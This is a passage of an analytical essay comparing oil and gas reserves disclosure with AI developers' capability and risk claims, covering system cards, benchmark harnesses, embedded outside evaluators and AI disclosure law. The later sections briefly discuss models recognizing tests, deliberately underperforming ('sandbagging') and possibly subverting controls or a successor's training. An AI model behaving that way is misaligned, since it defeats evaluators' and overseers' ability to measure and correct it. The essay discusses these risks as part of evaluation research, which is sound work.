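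If the companies had made unbiased central forecasts, about half would have been too high, so a share of two-thirds suggests optimism, though less than in Norway. A small error is enough to cause such a shortfall. In the earlier decline-curve example, raising the annual decline from 10% to 11% cuts the well's lifetime output by about a tenth. The newspaper's benchmark was also a forecast, because most of the 30 years were still to come.

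The forecasts companies gave investors may have differed from the figures they booked as proved reserves. A company that booked a more cautious figure could miss its forecast by 10% and still recover all its proved barrels, but a company that booked the forecast itself would, with the same miss, have overstated its reserves.

### Price changes and other revisions

Companies report revisions as a single figure that combines the effects of price and well performance, as RBN Energy explains. Price can easily have the larger effect. The average price of West Texas Intermediate crude roughly halved from 2014 to 2015 and fell again in 2016. The 50 largest companies by US reserves reported 4.1 billion barrels of downward oil revisions for 2015, according to a study carried by Oil & Gas 360.

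It happened again in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand and the average oil price fell by about a third. EY's *US oil and gas reserves, production and ESG benchmarking study* (2025) adds up the net revisions of the 40 largest companies. The percentages compare each year's revision with reserves at the start of that year, and those in the last row use the start of 2020:

| Year | Oil, million barrels | Change | Gas, billion cubic feet | Change |
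|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −4,938 | −16% | −18,812 | −11% |
| 2021 | +1,872 | +7% | +12,264 | +8% |
| 2022 | +833 | +3% | −1,285 | −1% |
| 2023 | −867 | −3% | −14,453 | −7% |
| 2024 | +474 | +1% | −6,451 | −3% |
| Five years | −2,626 | −8% | −28,737 | −17% |

In 2020, new discoveries, extensions and improved recovery replaced 90% of the oil these companies produced. Including revisions, the ratio was −86%. Oil and gas revisions together removed about 8.2 billion boe that year. For comparison, companies removed just over 9.3 billion boe of previously reported proved reserves between 2003 and 2008, according to Ryder Scott (2012), which led to penalties and lawsuits. If that total includes both of Shell's restatements, Shell accounts for more than 60% of it.

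Some regions lose a far larger share of their proved reserves than others when prices fall. EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026) reports that the main US gas price fell 13% that year and that Louisiana's proved gas reserves fell 26%. EY notes that the Haynesville shale, which lies partly in Louisiana, is relatively expensive to produce from. Many of its wells were presumably barely profitable, so a small price drop could remove a lot of gas from proved reserves even though it was still in the ground.

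If engineers' proved estimates were cautious, most revisions should be upward when prices are steady. In 2024 the oil price used to estimate reserves fell only 2%, and upward revisions totaled 1.1 billion barrels, compared with 0.6 billion for downward revisions. EY attributed the downward revisions mainly to price, so the revisions with other causes were mostly upward, as expected. But the largest increases came partly from new wells drilled between existing ones. Barrels added this way reflect a decision to spend more money, so they are weak evidence that the original estimates were cautious.

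The five-year totals look worse. The average oil price rose from about $57 a barrel in 2019 to $76.63 in 2024, which alone should have produced a net increase, but revisions removed 2.6 billion barrels. Gas revisions were slightly negative even in 2022, when prices were at a recent high. Something other than price must have reduced the estimates.

Changes in drilling plans are a likely reason, because the five-year rule can disqualify undrilled locations whatever the oil or gas price. Companies may also have added some barrels back under another heading, such as extensions. EY's totals do not separate these causes from errors in judging the geology. But the totals lack the steady increase that true 90% estimates should produce, which is consistent with Harrell and Cronquist's view that many proved figures are closer to central estimates.

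The US pattern may not hold elsewhere. In 2023, when the companies EY studied reported net downward revisions, the 175 listed companies in the EIA's worldwide count gained 3.4 billion boe from revisions. Some of that gain may have come from production-sharing contracts, which give companies more barrels when prices fall.

EY (2026), which now covers the 30 largest companies, reports that gas revisions turned positive in 2025 for the first time since 2021. The companies' gas reserves rose 14%. Their oil reserves fell by less than 1%, and for the first time since at least 2021 they added less oil through drilling and improved recovery than they produced. EY contrasts this with 2023, when market-related write-downs caused the shortfall in reserves replacement. The figures predate the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, which raised prices. If the average price for 2026 is higher than for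 2025, many companies will probably report upward revisions, but these will be little evidence of their engineers' accuracy.

### Undeveloped reserves after 2009

The 2008 rules let companies claim reserves at undrilled locations farther from a producing well. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that proved undeveloped reserves rose markedly immediately after the change at the companies it studied. It also found that these reserves had become more closely correlated with the companies' market value.

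The rule change coincided with the shale boom, so the rule's effect is hard to isolate. Shale producers drill many similar wells across a wide area, so they had good reason to report more undrilled locations. A company with more good land to drill should be worth more, so the correlation with market value does not show that investors were misled.

By 2016, low prices had forced companies to cut their drilling budgets, which made doubtful bookings easier to see. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Energy companies facing scrutiny over undrilled reserves and resources estimates* (2016) connected the growing scrutiny with the looser rules. It cited a Bloomberg article from that June about "billions" in proved shale reserves that had suddenly become unproved. Even if an engineer had estimated those reserves correctly, the company would have had to remove them if it could no longer afford to drill the wells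 in time.

Managers have considerable discretion over how many locations count, because they write the plan that qualifies them. A company with plenty of good locations might expect to drill 60 a year but adopt a plan for 100. It could then count two-thirds more locations, and nobody could prove the plan unrealistic until the company fell behind.

The SEC's staff check for this in their letters to companies, which the agency has published since August 2004. A low rate of development, one of the issues on Lee's list, is a good warning sign, but a normal rate can be misleading. Suppose a company has 500 undrilled locations, drills 100 a year and adds 100 new ones. It develops 20% a year, which fits a five-year plan. But if it always drills the newest locations, it will never reach the other 400, so the staff also need to know when the company first booked each location.

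The letters cannot show how common such problems are across the industry, because the staff question companies whose figures look odd, not a random sample. A company may also reply with a good reason for the delay.

### What happened when the rules changed

Canada replaced its definition of proved reserves in 2003, six years before the new US rule took effect, so *The Informational Effects of Tightening Oil and Gas Disclosure Rules* (Badia, Duro and colleagues, 2020) uses each country as a comparison for the other. Canadian companies made large downward revisions in 2003 and US companies did not, according to *Striking oil with more precision in financial regulation* (2019), a summary by IESE, the Spanish business school where three of the researchers worked. The Canadian companies tended to blame prices, but a general fall in prices would have affected companies in both countries. The difference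 is fairly good evidence that the old Canadian definition had let companies book optimistic estimates.

The US evidence is less convincing. IESE's chart shows a sharp fall in 2008, a year before companies could use the new rule. They still had to base their estimates on the December 31 price, which was very low that year. Canadian companies mainly used forecast prices, so they had less reason to cut their estimates. IESE also credits the new 90% threshold, but in the United States it applies only to companies that use probabilistic methods.

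The researchers found that share prices followed reserves reports more closely under the new rules. The reports were also more closely associated with a narrower bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. The spread tends to narrow when traders worry less that someone else knows more than they do. So investors seem to have found the new reports more useful, but this does not show that the fields later produced the reported barrels.

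Canadian companies also report probable reserves, which show how wide the range of an estimate is. Between 2004 and 2011, companies with a larger gap between their P90 and P50 figures later had more volatile share prices and higher credit risk. There was little sign that managers had manipulated the ranges. Few US companies publish the same information.

Accounting rules can also affect the credibility of reserves estimates. Hellman, Ivanova and Pan (2023), in *The Interplay between International Financial Reporting and Local Disclosure Rules*, studied Canadian companies after they adopted international accounting standards. The switch weakened the connection between the companies' reserves reports and their accounts, and the reserves estimates became less credible even though the rules for making them had not changed. Auditors have less reason to question an estimate that has little effect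 on the accounts they audit.

### How investors and rivals react

Scholtens and Wagenaar's *Revisions of international firms' energy reserves* studied 100 revisions in 17 countries between 2000 and 2010 and found that companies' share prices moved much more around the announcement of a downward revision than an upward one. Managers therefore have a reason to delay a cut and hope that good news will offset it, as Shell's managers did with Gorgon.

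Rival companies also react to reserves reports. *Disclosure Regulation and Competitive Interactions* (Badia, Duro and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,843 reports by 361 North American companies between 2002 and 2011. When one company reported that its reserves had doubled, a competitor's shares fell by an average of 0.08% to 0.09%, and the competitor's investment that year was higher by about 0.4% of its assets. These effects are small, but each is a response to only one company's report. They were stronger among companies that shared a location or a pipeline, and after the rules changed.

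If competitors were spending money in response to these figures, they presumably found them informative. The results also support the oil companies' complaint that detailed disclosure helps their rivals. But the results don't measure the accuracy of the estimates, since a competitor can respond to an estimate that later proves wrong.

### Honest error or manipulation?

Bratvold and his coauthors reject bad luck as an explanation for the errors in Norway's forecasts, because luck should produce good surprises about as often as bad ones, and most of the surprises were bad. The other explanations they consider are sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration to get projects approved.

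But forecasts can be too high on average even if every engineer is honest and unbiased. Suppose a company has 90 possible projects that would each produce 100 million barrels. Its engineers estimate 80 million for a third of them, 100 million for another third and 120 million for the rest. If the company approves only projects with an estimate of at least 110 million, it will choose the 30 that its engineers overestimated, and each will produce 17% less than estimated.

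The researchers suspect some deception because forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needed higher production to look profitable. The oil price in the same year explained only 5% of the variation in the smoothed shortfall, but the price three years earlier explained 57%. Honest errors could create the same pattern. For example, if a higher oil price let the company in the example above approve any project forecast to produce more than 90 million barrels, its average forecast would be 110 million and the shortfall only 9%.

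The 57% figure is also weaker evidence of a correlation than it appears, because a smoothed series covering about 20 years contains few independent observations and the researchers tried several lags. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias*, a later study of 71 Norwegian forecasts, looked at features that might predict the bias, including oil prices, field size and reservoir complexity, and found that they did not explain it.

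Manipulation should leave other signs. If managers adjust estimates to reach a target, many companies will report replacement ratios just above 100% and few just below it. A company might also record increases at once and decreases years later, or report far larger reserves for a field than its partners do, as Shell did at Gorgon. Such a gap doesn't prove manipulation, though, because partners can honestly disagree about method, as they did at Ormen Lange.

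Internal documents are the best evidence because they can show what managers believed when they reported a figure. Published revisions can mislead. After 1998, Shell raised the proved reserves of its mature fields to the central estimate, which made its estimates less cautious. The change appeared as an upward revision, so an outsider using the test at the start of this section would have taken it as a sign that Shell's estimates were cautious.

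## How do AI capability and risk claims compare with reserves estimates?

AI developers make capability claims, about what a model can or cannot do, and risk claims, about how likely or severe harm from it is. Like reserves estimates, both depend on expert judgment and inside information. But no regulator prescribes how to calculate them, and developers change their models, and sometimes their own rules, within months. Risk claims are also harder to test, because a claim that a disaster is unlikely can look right for years even if it is wrong, whereas production eventually shows how much oil a field can yield.

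### System cards, risk reports and thresholds

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it chose. Many cards compare the model with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published a system card for an update to GPT-5.6, reporting that neither of the new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It therefore kept the same safeguards.

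Being cautious means estimating low for oil reserves but high for a dangerous AI capability. OpenAI tests capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It tests safety, such as how a model responds to people with mental health problems, at the lowest reasoning settings because they account for most use. These safety tests fairly measure typical behavior but not the worst case.

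Oil companies nearly always gain from a larger reserves figure, so outsiders know to suspect overstatement. An AI developer may be tempted to overstate or understate a model's capabilities, depending on what the figure is for. OpenAI advertised that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That score helps to sell the model, but it also makes it harder to argue that the model would be of little use to a hacker.

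Some developers also publish broader risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument as a series of claims graded in words. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concludes that its Claude models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and it considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not discovered "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1 in 20 chance and another might take it to mean 1 in 200, much as oil companies differed over "reasonable certainty".

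Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with four arguments, which draw on its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It says each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger claim if they are fairly independent. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time, but if the same weakness defeats both, they will both miss it 20% of the time. The ten oil fields in the earlier example had the same problem when their errors shared a cause. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which is one possible shared weakness.

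Anthropic sets its thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It lists three new versions that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, and the August report mentions updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show what it changed. Even so, a company that writes its own thresholds can bring a model within them by changing the thresholds rather than the model. The SEC, by contrast, kept its definition of proved reserves for thirty years and took public comments before replacing it.

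### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules on these claims, but none sets a standard of confidence comparable to the 90% probability in the SEC's rules:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act |
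| Who sets the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Standard of confidence | None | None | A safety margin of no fixed size |

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no minimum probability. Like the SEC's rule on internal controls for reserves, it mostly requires companies to describe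 what they do.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would therefore probably not be liable just because an honest estimate turned out wrong, and the same is true of a petroleum engineer.

New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely, but gave developers less time to report incidents. Congress could still override both laws. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the fall, would have preempted a good deal of state law.

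The EU's code is the most demanding. Developers that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they will accept, and allow a margin for the limits of their tests. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, use independent outside evaluators. But they may estimate risk in numbers or in words, and they choose the size of the margin. In 2000, the SEC's staff similarly expected caution from oil companies but declined to say how much.

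### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, connects each model to the games through a harness, the software that controls what the model can see and remember between moves.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference was larger at low reasoning effort, where it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that it scored 100% with the adapted one.

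The difference comes mainly from memory. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded that model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

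Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapted one to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI has a good argument that the adapted harness is closer to how its customers use the model. The higher score is also more relevant to danger, because someone trying to misuse the model could turn on the same settings.

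The choice of harness affects an AI system's score much as the choice of oil price affects a reserves estimate. In the 2008 example, the choice of price alone changed a well's reserves by 30%, and the SEC eventually told every company which price to use. Nobody has prescribed a harness, so a developer can lead with whichever result it prefers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score in its opening. ARC Prize published both scores the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

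### Two models, three rankings

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on it. Epoch also gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

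*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Many measure progress over older models instead of comparing models with people, and developers sometimes train a model to do well on a benchmark. Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, require a model to gather context and use tools.

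Epoch's test is closer to a real job, but the job is at one research organization, whose standards the graders applied. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a different winner in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 realistic tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

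An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The overall ranking would have misled a buyer who wanted a model for programming.

Petroleum engineers' methods also give different results, 14% apart in the AAPG's example, but they all estimate the same quantity, the oil in one reservoir. "Capability" has no natural unit like the barrel, so two benchmarks can give different results without either containing an error.

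### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work with information that the companies do not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about its models would help criminals or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outsiders to examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

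OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary considerably:

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require some redactions |
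| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

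*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR's working arrangements, and Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic has no veto. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Under one unusual term, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

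METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than independent assessment. He also argued that the program fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes the organization's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

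The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise during that period, for example if a misaligned model interferes with the training of its successor. A similar rule at Shell would have let auditors report only on developed reserves, when 88% of the barrels Shell removed were undeveloped. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take complaints directly to that committee. Shell's reserves auditor had no such route to the board until after the scandal.

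Evaluators also disagree with the companies about how much readers should see. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation, reported that both companies had sought control over what outside evaluators published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

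A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but declined to give the committee the missing passages. Oil companies made a similar argument against detailed disclosure in 2008, and there is some evidence that competitors respond to reserves reports. But investors can compare an oil company's reserves with its later production, whereas readers of METR's assessment have no such record.

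In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic could take away METR's authority whenever it liked. The second point is hard to dispute, because outside evaluation is largely voluntary. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

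### An estimate much like a reserves estimate

That disagreement concerned one of the AI claims that most resemble a reserves estimate. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version as well as the public one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

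METR calculated the factor as 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Harrell and Cronquist would presumably have agreed, since they advise engineers to round reserves to two significant figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in July, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

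METR's own estimate depends heavily on expert judgment. Most of its team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is proportionally as wide as the P90 to P10 range in the example oil field, although "would not have been surprised" is less precise than a probability.

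The benchmark evidence alone gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Probabilistic reserves estimates have the same weakness, because their range depends on what the analyst decides to vary.

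In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far larger estimate, putting their personal speedup from AI at about 12 times. METR gave this little weight because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the faster progress, but it called that estimate subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

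Anthropic has commercial reasons to care about such numbers, as Shell did about its replacement ratio. Fast progress attracts customers and investors, but crossing a threshold can require costly safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, the company has also filed to sell shares to the public, so buyers may be able to sue over material misstatements in its registration statement. There is no evidence that Anthropic's wording was dishonest, and it gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

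### Claims that events may never test

Production from enough oil fields eventually shows whether engineers' probabilities were right, but rare disasters provide almost no such evidence. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is actually 5%. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, compared with 90% if the developer is right. Ten quiet years would therefore do little to show which figure is correct, and better evidence would come only from a catastrophe.

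Tests can only partly replace experience. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a new safety test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. If the test had 100 runs, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, a developer would need about three million runs without one, in conditions that resembled real use.

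Capability claims are easier to check than risk claims. A claim that a model cannot do something is especially easy to check, because one success disproves it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games was low until OpenAI changed two settings. Smaller incidents may also provide some evidence about risk, just as revisions provide evidence about reserves before a field is exhausted. But if a model causes few small accidents, that doesn't necessarily mean it is unlikely to cause a large one.

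### Models that change, and models that recognize tests

Estimates of oil and gas reserves usually improve with time because the rock stays the same while engineers learn about it, whereas AI developers replace the models they have just measured. On ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, all with the standard harness. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report on November 5, sixteen weeks after the July date to which the review's conclusion applied. An audit of an oil company's reserves is still useful after sixteen weeks, but by then an AI risk assessment may describe a model that the developer's own staff no longer use. Brinsa points out that the delay matters more if each model helps to build the next one.

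Unlike a reservoir, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. A model might follow the rules only when it recognizes a test, or deliberately perform badly to appear less capable than it is. Developers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and Anthropic's risk report treats it as a separate threat.

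This makes collecting more data, the usual remedy for uncertainty, less effective. Drilling ten more wells generally narrows the range of a reserves estimate, but running a thousand more tests does not help much if the model recognizes all of them. That is one reason Apollo wants to examine training and internal use as well as the finished model. At OpenAI, it will also check whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert the company's controls.

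## What would a standard modelled on the reserves rules ask of AI developers?

Nobody appears to have proposed modeling AI disclosure on the oil and gas reserves rules. The nearest proposals borrow from financial accounting and from the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. The rules suggested below are therefore inferences from the history of reserves disclosure, and no AI developer has tried them as a set.

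In *One Year Later*, O'Reilly (2025) argued that AI developers should agree on common operating measures that auditors and investors could check, as American accountants did after the 1929 crash, but he thought it "too early to establish the standards themselves". His project later admitted that it "didn't get very far initially", because such a new technology had no standard language. The oil industry, by contrast, had an agreed definition of a barrel.

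### Why caution points the other way

Caution means estimating oil reserves low, because investors lose money if the oil is not there, but estimating dangerous capabilities high, because people may get hurt if a model can do more than its developer thought.

Suppose a developer estimates that its model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, with a 10% chance that the true figure is below 25% and a 10% chance that it is above 60%. An oil company with similar uncertainty about its reserves would report the low figure, here 25%, but a developer deciding on safeguards should plan for the high figure, 60%.

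The proved class therefore fits claims of safety better than claims of danger. "The model can complete at most 60% of these tasks" has a 90% chance of being true, so it could count as proved. If a regulator copied the old SEC rule and let developers report only proved dangers, the developer would report 25%, the most reassuring figure available. That would leave out the dangers that most need attention, so an AI standard should require, not just permit, developers to report possible dangers.

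An oil company leaves barrels it cannot prove out of its total, but a developer that cannot prove its model lacks a dangerous skill should assume the model has it. When the developer advertises the same skill to customers, the oil rule applies and the developer should claim only what it can prove. One test may therefore need two reported figures, because the cautious estimate is the high one for risk and the low one for marketing.

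### Grading three claims

METR publishes an estimate that suits this kind of grading. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has an even chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do timed software tasks, runs the model six times on each, and fits a curve relating success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

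Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Developers have released stronger models since, but the estimate is a useful example because its interval is so wide. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped when measured as ratios, the horizon has a 90% chance of being at least 7 hours and a 10% chance of being at least 37. The 7-hour figure is equivalent to proved reserves, and the 37-hour figure to the total that includes possible reserves.

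Someone could draw three quite different claims from the estimate:

| Claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can do at least half of METR's kind of task when the task takes an expert 5 hours | Proved | About a 98% chance, on METR's interval |
| It cannot do half of such tasks when they take an expert 24 hours | Probable at most | About a 79% chance, but the tests are weak at this length |
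| It can do half of the day-long jobs that a software company gives its engineers | None | METR did not test this |

The first claim is about usefulness, so the low end of the interval matters. The claim could still fall to a lower class, because METR calculates its interval as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if those times were off by as much as people usually differ, a horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That could lower the estimate from 12 hours to about 5.2, and the claim would then barely qualify as probable. METR could settle the matter by timing more people on long tasks. METR (2026) disclosed that when it enlarged its test in January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

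The second claim, that the model's horizon is below 24 hours, would matter for safety if a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached that level. METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR (2026) noted that none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours. New tasks could move the claim up a class. If the model solved ten or fewer of 30 tasks of about 24 hours each, the claim would be much stronger, because a model that could really do half of such tasks would have only about a 5% chance of solving so few. A better harness could move the claim down again. Even a proved claim would not rule out misuse, since a criminal who can retry a task does not need a 50% success rate.

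The third claim needs evidence from a workplace. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do 8 hours of an experienced professional's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark forecasts with OpenAI's published data on its internal use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times what OpenAI observed. Naam derived the forecasts from Epoch's index, not METR's measurements, and critics objected that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible. Even if those problems account for most of the gap, the benchmark is a poor basis for a claim about jobs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had not published comparable data.

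Grading would also clarify claims that developers and evaluators now make in words. METR (2026) was uncertain whether a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research, but thought it "unlikely". The claim that the model could not do so would be graded as proved if "unlikely" means a chance below 10%, but only as probable if it means 30%, and a regulator might respond differently to the two grades.

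But the 90% level is too low for the worst harms. An oil company with ten fields can expect errors to cancel out, but nine safe models do not offset a disaster caused by a tenth. If ten developers each make a safety claim with a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong. A standard would need a stricter class for catastrophic risks, which today's tests could seldom support. Numbers might also give a false impression of precision. Norwegian oil companies had decades of production data, which AI evaluators have no equivalent of, and most of their fields still fell below the low forecast.

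### Reliable tests and fixed conditions

An AI evaluation could count as "reliable technology", in the SEC's sense, if repeated runs gave similar results and its past scores had predicted what models did in real use. Many benchmarks would meet only the first condition. Their scores could support claims about performance on the benchmark, but not about how well a model would do real work or how dangerous it would be.

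The SEC lets an oil company base an estimate on another reservoir only if that reservoir is no better than the new one. A standard for AI would need to reverse this rule. A developer that infers a new model's safety from an older model's record should have to show that the older model was at least as capable and had at least as much access to tools. New models are usually more capable, so this would rule out many such arguments, or at least leave them as weak support for other evidence.

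Dangerous capabilities are difficult to test in the field. Developers cannot let a model help build a real biological weapon to check whether a laboratory test was right, so a strict rule could leave the most important safety claims without any qualifying method. Developers could run partial tests, such as whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, but they should then claim no more than those tests support. This limit would be uncomfortable for a company about to release a model, as the SEC's commercial tests were for companies that had gas but no customers.

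A regulator or standards body would set fixed reference conditions for AI scores, much as the reserves rules use a 12-month average price. It would specify the harness, the reasoning effort and the amount of computing power, and every developer would report a result on those terms. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much fixing these conditions could matter.

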